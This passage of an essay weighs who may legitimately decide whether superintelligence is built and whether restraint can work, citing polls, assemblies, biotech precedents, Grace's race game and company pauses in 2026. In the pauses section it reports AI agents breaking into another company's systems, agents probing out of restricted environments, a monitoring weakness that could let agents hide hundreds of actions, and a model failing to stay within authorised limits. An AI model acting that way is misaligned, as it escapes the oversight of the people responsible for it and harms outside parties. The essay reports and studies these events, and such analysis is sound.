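It is also impossible to obtain the consent that the premise requires. If all but one in a million of the world's eight billion people agreed, 8,000 would still refuse, and small children and people not yet born cannot consent at all. A rule that gave each person a veto would forbid most power stations, and it would forbid superintelligence permanently.

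Requiring everyone's consent would also forbid a ban on superintelligence. A woman with a failing heart never agreed to forgo a treatment that superintelligence might bring, and people like her bear the harm of delay. A ban would stop others from helping her, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than like staying on the beach. Its supporters therefore need a better defense than the one they sometimes give, that the ban didn't give her the disease and nobody owes her an invention. A stronger argument is that a rescuer may not use every means. The police may stop an ambulance driver who would drive through a crowd to reach his patient, and the patient has no right to be reached that way. How convincing this argument is depends on how much danger superintelligence really poses to everyone else.

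The third premise is close to true. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Sanders's complaint that the public has had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution. Elected legislatures' decision not to stop AI companies is weak evidence of public approval, though the companies can cite it in their defense. American voters also can't consent for Kenyans, and customers who pay for a chatbot haven't agreed to whatever else the company builds with their money.

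So the argument supports the claim that those who impose the risk owe a justification to everyone exposed to it, and that the decision should come from a procedure the people exposed have reason to accept. It does not prove that building superintelligence is wrong, or settle which procedure to use and who should run it.

### Expertise, being affected, and the vote

A dentist may know that your tooth should come out, but that doesn't give her the right to hold you down and pull it. Superior knowledge doesn't by itself confer authority, and David Estlund, as Rost recounts, calls the mistake of assuming it does the "expert/boss fallacy." Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to decide better than chance. A coin toss would treat everyone just as equally, but hardly anyone wants laws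 made that way. He objects to rule by experts because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and someone who reasonably doubts an expert's claim to rule has no duty to obey.

A laboratory knows more than anyone about its own systems, including how often a model broke the rules during testing. But it has no special knowledge of how much danger is worth accepting for a cure for heart disease, and it profits if people accept the danger. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority supports a better defence of a laboratory's right to decide. On his view, an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can judge this from its record without understanding its reasoning. A laboratory can build such a record in handling frequent, minor failures, but not in preventing a catastrophe that would happen only once.

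Parliaments and the United Nations have a weaker claim to decide on the basis of expertise, though they can acquire some expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute gives ministers the government's own test results, and the UN has set up a scientific panel on AI. Both bodies advise, which fits Estlund's distinction between expertise and authority.

Being affected by a decision seems a more natural ground for having a say in it. It isn't enough by itself, since a rejected suitor has no vote on whom a woman marries, however much her choice affects him. But he has no claim to marry her, and people do have a claim not to be killed. If superintelligence could kill everyone, everyone has that claim at stake, and a laboratory with a few thousand employees represents almost none of them. The American Congress represents about 4% of humanity. The UN includes nearly every country, but its delegates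 represent governments, many of which nobody elected. In its General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In its Security Council, any of five countries can block a binding decision.

The third ground is a procedure that gives people an equal vote. Thomas Christiano defends it by arguing that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can easily recognise, as an equal vote does. Hélène Landemore argues that groups who think in varied ways can reach better decisions than individual experts, so democratic decisions need not be less informed. A company's board fails this test because it answers to its owners. A parliament passes it for its own citizens, although a majority isn't entitled to do anything it likes with a minority's lives. The UN does poorly on it, as Tuvalu and the Security Council illustrate.

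A national parliament therefore has a better claim to forbid superintelligence than to permit it. A ban binds mainly people who live under that parliament's laws, most of whom can vote against it at the next election, whereas permission exposes people abroad to the risks without giving them a vote. The ban may also hurt patients abroad, but their own countries remain free to do the research. This advantage disappears if the parliament also tries to stop everybody else. The Sanders–Casar proposal would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Other countries would need to consent to those agreements themselves.

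In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2022) note that much of the regulation of AI consists of non-binding ethics guidelines from transnational bodies. They assume, rather than prove, that global AI governance should be at least minimally democratic and fair. In their view, a theory of such governance should examine democratic values, political bodies and ways of making decisions together. It should treat fairness as covering who gets the benefits and burdens of transformative AI, as well as how AI systems treat individuals. It should also build the mechanisms of governance into a society's basic institutions instead of confining them to AI technology.

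Someone who thinks the best-informed should rule will reject this assumption, but Estlund's argument is a reason to accept it. These requirements are useful even though they don't describe any actual institution. For example, a UN vote might look democratic if we only count the votes, but less so if we also ask which people each delegate speaks for and whether the result binds a company in California. The requirement about benefits and burdens applies to the complaints of the patient and the signatory, who both object to how these would be shared.

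### Who would certify that a prohibition can end

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, launched the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tries to build consent into the rule. Its prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Rost reports over 133,000 signatories. In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that this is a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, and calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the purpose accurately, but the effect on a company that has to stop work until most of the world's experts agree would be much the same as a ban.

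Neither condition specifies who decides when it has been met. Scientists would have to agree on how a particular project will be conducted, which is harder than agreeing on a measurement. Researchers inside the companies know the systems best but have money and careers at stake, while those outside may lack access. In climate science, scientists review the research for a panel, and governments then approve the summary line by line. But that procedure took many years to establish, and the panel reports on published research, whereas an AI company might keep the decisive results secret.

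Nobody has said whose support counts as public support, how large a majority makes it strong, or whether people may withdraw it after work has begun. A company that wanted the prohibition lifted could also spend heavily to persuade the public.

These gaps are normal in a one-sentence statement, and legislators can fill them. Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 did so for reactors. Before a company could build a major nuclear plant, the radiation safety authority had to give a preliminary opinion, the council of the host municipality had to agree, and the government had to find the plant in line with the overall good of society. Parliament could then uphold or reject the government's decision. A law on superintelligence could easily assign each question to a named body in the same way. The local veto would be harder to copy because superintelligence would affect every municipality on Earth.

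*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published by a wider coalition in March 2026, repeats both conditions. It adds a principle headed "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions", under which decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". The principle doesn't specify how people should give or refuse that support.

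According to a second press release by Hardin (2026), the coalition wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its supporters include faith groups, trade unions and conservative media figures, and the declaration's website lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations. Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama, both signed. Agreement between people so far apart politically is good evidence that the worry isn't partisan, but it doesn't show that the public consents, because the signatories are self-selected. Even the 133,000 signatories of the 2025 statement are about one in 60,000 people worldwide.

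### What people answer when pollsters ask

Polls avoid that problem by choosing the people who answer, although the pollster still chooses the question. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, gave respondents a description of "superhuman AI" and lists of possible benefits and risks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published that poll along with its statement, and tested the declaration's principles in its *New Poll* (2026). Three more polls date from September 2026, when warnings by AI researchers were in the news. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes another poll by Bryson Gillette. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results of a survey for Politico, and Common Dreams gives the results of a poll by Data for Progress.

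| Reported by | Respondents in the US | What they were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Ways to develop superhuman AI, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters | Agree or disagree with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
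| Common Dreams | over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Support or oppose companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
| The Blaze | 2,064 adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |

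Support for stopping AI development depends on which other options people are given. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These questions concern AI in general, and people may well be stricter about superintelligence. Even so, a politician who cites the 68% as a demand for a pause should also mention that only 30% chose to stop when they could choose to slow down instead.

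People also agree with several proposals at once. In the 2025 poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. In the same poll, 64% were cautious about superhuman AI, including about 30% of all respondents who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it on conditions. Yet 58% considered an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it.

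FLI campaigns for a prohibition, and some of its claims overstate its poll results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone who didn't answer "as quickly as possible", including people who were unsure or content with normal business development. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the institute had asked humanity, though it had polled 2,000 Americans. In the 2026 poll, respondents also chose between two long visions of AI. One protected children, relationships and privacy, kept humans in charge and held companies to account, while the other avoided heavy rules and let markets decide. The first won by 80% to 10%, but respondents who cared only about protecting children would have had to choose the whole package.

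Evidence from other countries is thinner. A Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), gives the results of the Politico survey in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with over 2,000 respondents in each. Between 45% and 51% thought AI was advanced enough and its development should pause, while between 31% and 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue. Those six countries have about 8% of the world's population.

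The public is less sure who should decide than what should be decided. In 2025, Bryson Gillette's respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies fourth. People who knew least about what AI can do put the companies first. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% of 1,330 respondents wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The preference for scientists among Bryson Gillette's respondents is in some tension with Estlund's point, although many of them may only have wanted scientists to advise.

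### Freedom of inquiry

Some scientists object to deciding by vote which research goes ahead, because a majority could forbid whatever it finds frightening or offensive. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories, and its biology and farming suffered. On this view, the people who work in a laboratory should decide what it investigates.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher examines how far freedom of inquiry goes. He starts from John Stuart Mill's idea that free inquiry is valuable because it helps people work out how to live. But research can also damage other people's chances of living as they choose. His main example is research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less able than others. Results that seem unfavourable harm the group's members, while favourable results help them little because the prejudice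 persists. Prejudiced people also tend to overrate weak evidence for what they already believe. Where both conditions hold, Kitcher thinks researchers have a moral duty not to do the work. He still opposes a legal ban, because it would look like an attempt to suppress an awkward truth and would strengthen the prejudice.

His reasoning only partly applies to superintelligence. The duty carries over fairly well, since people who are killed can't work out how to live. His argument against a legal ban doesn't, because stopping a training run would not give credibility to a false belief about anybody. Training a frontier model is also an action as well as an inquiry, and it produces a machine that can act. A chemist's freedom to study nerve agents has never included a right to keep a tank of one at home. His objection to a ban is much stronger against rules on what researchers may write or calculate.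 It would apply to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge, but mostly not to a limit on the computation used in training.

Kitcher also describes an ideal he calls well-ordered science, in which the research agenda matches what citizens would choose after learning from experts what each line of work could offer and hearing one another's needs. He doesn't propose putting research to a popular vote, since people without that instruction, which a pollster's ten-minute questionnaire can't provide, might choose badly even by their own standards.

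### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly comes closer. Organisers select perhaps a hundred people by lottery so that they resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear experts and campaigners from different sides over several weekends, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

The best-known success is Ireland's citizens' assembly, in which 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted, 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, which went further than most politicians had expected. In the referendum of May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. A small group who had studied one of the country's most divisive questions had come close to the verdict of the whole electorate.

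Other assemblies' proposals have failed at referendum. In 2004, 160 randomly chosen residents of British Columbia, Canada, spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. Their proposal won 58% of the vote in a 2005 referendum, short of the 60% the government required, and 39% in a second referendum in 2009. A later Irish assembly proposed changes to the constitution's wording on family and care, and in 2024 voters heavily rejected the government's versions of those changes. Assembly members change their minds because of information that voters outside the assembly haven't learned.

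France's 150-member climate convention shows a different weakness. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

For superintelligence, an assembly could test the 2025 statement's second condition better than a poll could. Its members could question a laboratory's safety researchers, hear from patients who can't wait, and learn what society would give up by pausing. Much would depend on who chose the witnesses, and Estlund's challenge also applies, since being chosen by lottery doesn't give anyone the right to rule others. An assembly needs a parliament or a referendum to give its conclusions force. A legislature could include in a prohibition a promise to vote on lifting it only after an assembly makes a recommendation, and within six months of that recommendation.

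A national assembly would still leave out most of the people at risk. In 2021 a group of organisations tried to hold a global assembly on climate change. They picked places at random on a population map, recruited 100 people from 49 countries, and presented the assembly's declaration at that year's UN climate conference. Governments had no duty to respond. A similar assembly on superintelligence would include about eighteen people from India and four from the United States, and companies in California could lawfully continue developing it even if the assembly voted against it.

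## Whether a society can hold back a technology

Even a fair vote to forbid superintelligence would achieve little if somebody built it anyway. Many people expect that somebody would, and their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. If a technology is possible and useful, someone will build it.
2. If one party refrains, another will build it instead, so restraint changes only who builds it.
3. Restraint that changes only who builds a technology is pointless.
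4. Therefore, restraint is pointless.

The first premise is nearly impossible to refute because it gives no date. If nobody has built something after fifty years, a believer can say that somebody will in the next fifty. But the date matters, because if the best delay is about 22 years, as in Bostrom's example about humanity's survival, a ban that collapsed after 22 years would have lasted long enough. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

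Few people who use the argument believe the third premise. Those who say that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't usually think it matters enormously who builds it. They mean that restraint by the more careful party does harm, because it leaves the technology to someone less careful. That is a better argument, but it works only if the rival is close behind and the careful party could build the system safely.

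People who call restraint futile may mean that it never lasts for any technology, or only that it can't last for AI. One long-lived success is enough to refute the first claim, but even many successes with other technologies might not refute the second, because it depends on what AI is like and who is building it. Even so, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company delegates more and more of its research to AI systems, calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable".

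The belief that technology drives history has real effects even if it is false, a point that Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. A laboratory that is sure its rivals will develop a technology has a reason to develop it too, and its rivals can then cite that decision as proof that their competitors won't hold back.

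### Five cases from biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued halt to the riskiest. The American government based guidelines on this agreement in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the dangers seemed smaller than Berg's group had feared.

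The halt lasted about seven months and ended because the scientists had found a way to continue their work. It caused little delay, since by 1978 researchers had bacteria making human insulin. It was also easy to maintain because the field was small, many of its members depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of a failure to hold back a technology. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty took effect in 1975. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was expanding its own programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The treaty had no inspectors who could have exposed the programme before Boris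 Yeltsin admitted it existed in 1992.

The case supports part of the second premise, since American restraint didn't stop the Soviet Union. But it doesn't show that American restraint was pointless. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and is not known to have suffered from lacking biological ones. Most of the treaty's more than 180 members have no known biological weapons programme. The treaty still seems to have left the world with fewer such weapons, even though one great power broke it from the start, but nobody can say how many states would have built them without it.

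Societies have had more success holding back human reproductive cloning. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, although the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology alone doesn't explain the restraint. After nearly thirty years, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child. Disgust helped, as did the danger to the child, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. But few people want a clone badly enough to pay for one, so cloning is a poor test of whether a society can hold back a technology from which companies expect large profits.

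A scientist has broken the rule against heritable genome editing, which changes a child's genes in a way that the child can pass on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same conditions. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made such work a specific crime. A third edited child was born in 2019, and no further birth has been publicly confirmed.

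One man, He Jiankui, broke the norm after three years, and it then grew stronger. It may weaken again, since American start-ups raised money in 2025 to study embryo editing. More importantly, AI differs in how much harm one breach might do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, but if a single breach involving AI could kill everyone, a norm that recovered afterwards would be no use.

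The newest case is mirror life. Most of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They asked researchers not to make such bacteria, and funders not to pay for them, unless strong evidence showed they were safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Mirror bacteria were expected to be at least a decade away, so two years of restraint don't show whether it will last. But the case suggests that scientists can give up a goal of their own when they have invested little in it. This fits Winner's view that people choose most freely when a technology first arrives, a stage frontier AI has already passed.

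### Larger collections of cases

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas looked much more widely for cases of restraint. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Maas also has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but he says many of them need much more investigation.

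Maas thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back a technology, because they remember the weapons that exist and rarely hear about the ones nobody built. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

Sometimes, though, that assumption is right. Many of Maas's cases also have little to do with caution. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers' taste for petrol cars, which they thought more masculine and better for touring, but the poor batteries of the time probably mattered more. These cases show that accidents and bad decisions can stop a technology, but they are weak evidence that people can deliberately resist one that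 works and is profitable. Maas finds only a few cases in which treaties, reputation, public pressure or genuine worry about risks seem to have been decisive.

Grace's examples are more relevant, because she looks for technologies with obvious value that people slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills some 500,000 people a year. She also notes that countries with very different cultures have all barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, without any explicit agreement and although it might make them more competitive. So premise 1 is false for any period that matters to people now alive. But the vaccine case should also worry advocates of restraint, because it shows that a restriction can last for thirty years and be a terrible mistake.

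Whether AI is a special case is harder to settle. Maas concedes that it lacks several features that helped restrain technologies in the past, or has them only weakly. The projects that states abandoned tended to need many years of work with an uncertain result and nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies sell each model and use the money to build the next. A single institution often controlled the abandoned technology, so one decision could end it, but several companies in at least two countries are building frontier AI. The third feature is public aversion, and his essay is out of date on this. In 2022 few voters had an opinion about advanced AI, but by late 2026 most Americans in several polls wanted at least to slow it down.

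### When racing pays and when it doesn't

Competition is the main reason to think AI is different. Grace examines it with a simple game in which two parties each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one party builds, it takes 10 units from the other, as in an ordinary arms race. She then adds the possibility that either party destroys everything by building, in which case each loses 10 units. The table shows what one party can expect.

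| Own choice | Rival's choice | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Refrain | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Refrain | Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Refrain | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Without the risk, each party does better by building, whether the rival holds back (9 rather than 0) or builds (−1 rather than −10). Both therefore build and get −1 each, although they would have had 0 if neither had built. If disaster is certain, building only adds its cost to the loss, so neither party needs a treaty to stop. Grace (2023) explains the difference in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* by saying that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI.

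If the chance p that building ends in disaster is 50%, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. When the rival refrains, building yields 9 − 20p and refraining yields 0, so building is better only if p is below 45%. When the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10p and refraining yields −10, so building is better if p is below 90%.

Both parties always prefer neither building to both building, but how hard that outcome is to reach depends on the risk. Below 45%, either party could gain by cheating, so an agreement needs enforcement. Between 45% and 90%, neither would want to cheat if it were sure the other wouldn't, but a little suspicion is enough to break the agreement. At a 50% risk, for example, a party does better by building if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to build.

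Most researchers put the risk well below 45%. Grace reports that the median researcher in a survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and Hubinger's figure was above 10%. People with these estimates should race under these payoffs, which oddly treat extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8%. A company or country that put the risk at 10% would then stop if its rival stopped.

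A pessimist who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and would not build the technology alone would still build it if a rival did, because the rival would expose them to the disaster anyway. This holds for any risk below 90%, however bad extinction is. A single optimist who puts the risk at 1% can therefore draw the pessimist in. This is the most convincing case for the argument that the technology is inevitable, but it assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If competition makes both builders cut corners and raises the risk from 10% to more than 18%, the pessimist does better by staying out.

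In a more detailed model, Grace lets each party divide its effort between safety and speed. If the rival puts everything into speed and unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the best reply in her model is to put everything into safety, even though this leaves no chance of finishing first. Half of that safety work also makes the rival's system safer, which is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace doubts that her models are very good and says the results are sensitive to the settings. The most doubtful setting is the share of safety work that helps the rival, because a rival that ignores the research, or can't get hold of it, benefits much less.

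Anthropic's strategy relies on a similar benefit to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because job candidates ask about them. The party in Grace's model gives up the lead, but Amodei wants to keep it because he thinks a leading company has more influence over the others. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. I know of no good measurement of either effect, so I can't say which is larger.

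### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

The real race has many short rounds, so a company can pause for a few weeks, see what its rivals do and start again. Several such pauses took place in 2026.

| Company | What it stopped or put off | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
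| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

These were real sacrifices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions great cost and delays to research, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The company had strong reasons of its own, since its agents had broken into another company's systems and it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. In terms of Grace's game, it had seen that an uncontrolled system could also hurt its builder.

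The stops were also short, and each company decided for itself when to resume, although a company that wants to resume is a poor judge of whether it is ready. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its September pause to bar internet access and to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. But in October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

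OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Seven weeks after this became public, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model behaves better, the delay served its purpose. Either way, the decision applied to one product and did not limit how capable the next could be.

Anthropic's delay differs because no incident forced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company would not start pre-training its next model until at least January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic gave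 up roughly an eighth to a quarter of America's usual lead over China. Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

The delay covers only part of the company's work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. It also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. These moves might slow the company for longer than the delay does.

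None of this has visibly slowed the field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled with Amodei's calls to slow down. A company that works twice as fast but loses six weeks in a year still makes about 1.8 times its former progress. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so the true speedup may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for the loss of six weeks to cause a net slowdown.

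Written promises have been less durable than the pauses might suggest. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for the change, because a company that stops alone may only be replaced by a less careful one. But if every company adopted the same rule, only one with a significant lead would ever pause, and with companies a few months apart, there might be no such company. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that it will sometimes do more than it has promised, but its rivals can't plan on that, and they would need a promise they could rely on in order to stop as well.

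Financial pressure makes the next pause harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below what it had expected for the quarter, and that the company has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic has had to answer to public shareholders since it listed on the stock market on 19 November. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

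### Calls to slow down, and the opposition

The companies have asked for rules that would bind their rivals. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic called for a mechanism to let leading developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Sceptics quoted by Scientific American saw hype in the accompanying warnings about self-improving AI, and some thought the warnings could be a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good, but they are a reason to check who would gain from the details.

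Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to slow down, although ABC News (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026) judged that doing so would be harder than agreeing to it. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for slowing AI on purpose. The economics blog Noahpinion says the biggest question in that debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

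In the November essay Amodei proposes a law that does so. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model before using it to develop its successor. Anthropic has meanwhile imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The gap fits the game, in which a company that wants a slower race but is afraid of losing it will accept a much longer delay if its competitors have to accept it too. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

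Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his objection is about competition, which a treaty could address. If he would not, competition with China does not explain his objection, and the disagreement is about whether anyone can build such systems safely. Mowshowitz finds no argument in the essay that they can. Mowshowitz also thinks the promise to give evaluators the same access as employees has been partly weakened, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

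Others want a law that goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar answered Amodei's essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and renewed his call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

The opposition comes from companies as well as politicians. When the leading laboratories agreed in September, Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that month that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia earns most of its money from the data centres that a slowdown would leave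 unbuilt, which is a reason to discount Huang's view somewhat, just as Amodei's position is a reason to discount Amodei's.

The White House matters more than either company, because only governments can bind every developer. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him. In September, however, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a law. Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Until he agrees or his term ends in January 2029, a binding American limit on the pace of AI would need many Republican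 votes.

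## When power exceeds the capacity of institutions

Until a binding limit exists, courts, regulators and ministries have to govern whatever AI companies build. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November that AI is reshaping economies, societies and security faster than institutions can adapt. He may well be right, but institutions can fall behind in several ways that don't all have the same remedy.

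### Five abilities

A river authority that has to stop factories from poisoning a river needs five abilities, and it can lack any one of them while having the other four.

- *Detecting.* If nobody takes samples, the authority learns about the poison from dead fish.
- *Understanding.* The laboratory finds an unfamiliar compound in the samples and files it as harmless.
- *Deciding in time.* Everyone agrees that the compound is dangerous, but the hearing is in March and the factory empties its tanks in October.
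- *Enforcing.* The authority orders the factory to stop, but the fine is smaller than the price of a filter, or the factory is across a border.
- *Correcting.* The factory stops, but the poison stays in the riverbed. Or the authority has banned the wrong compound and nobody has the power to revise the rule.

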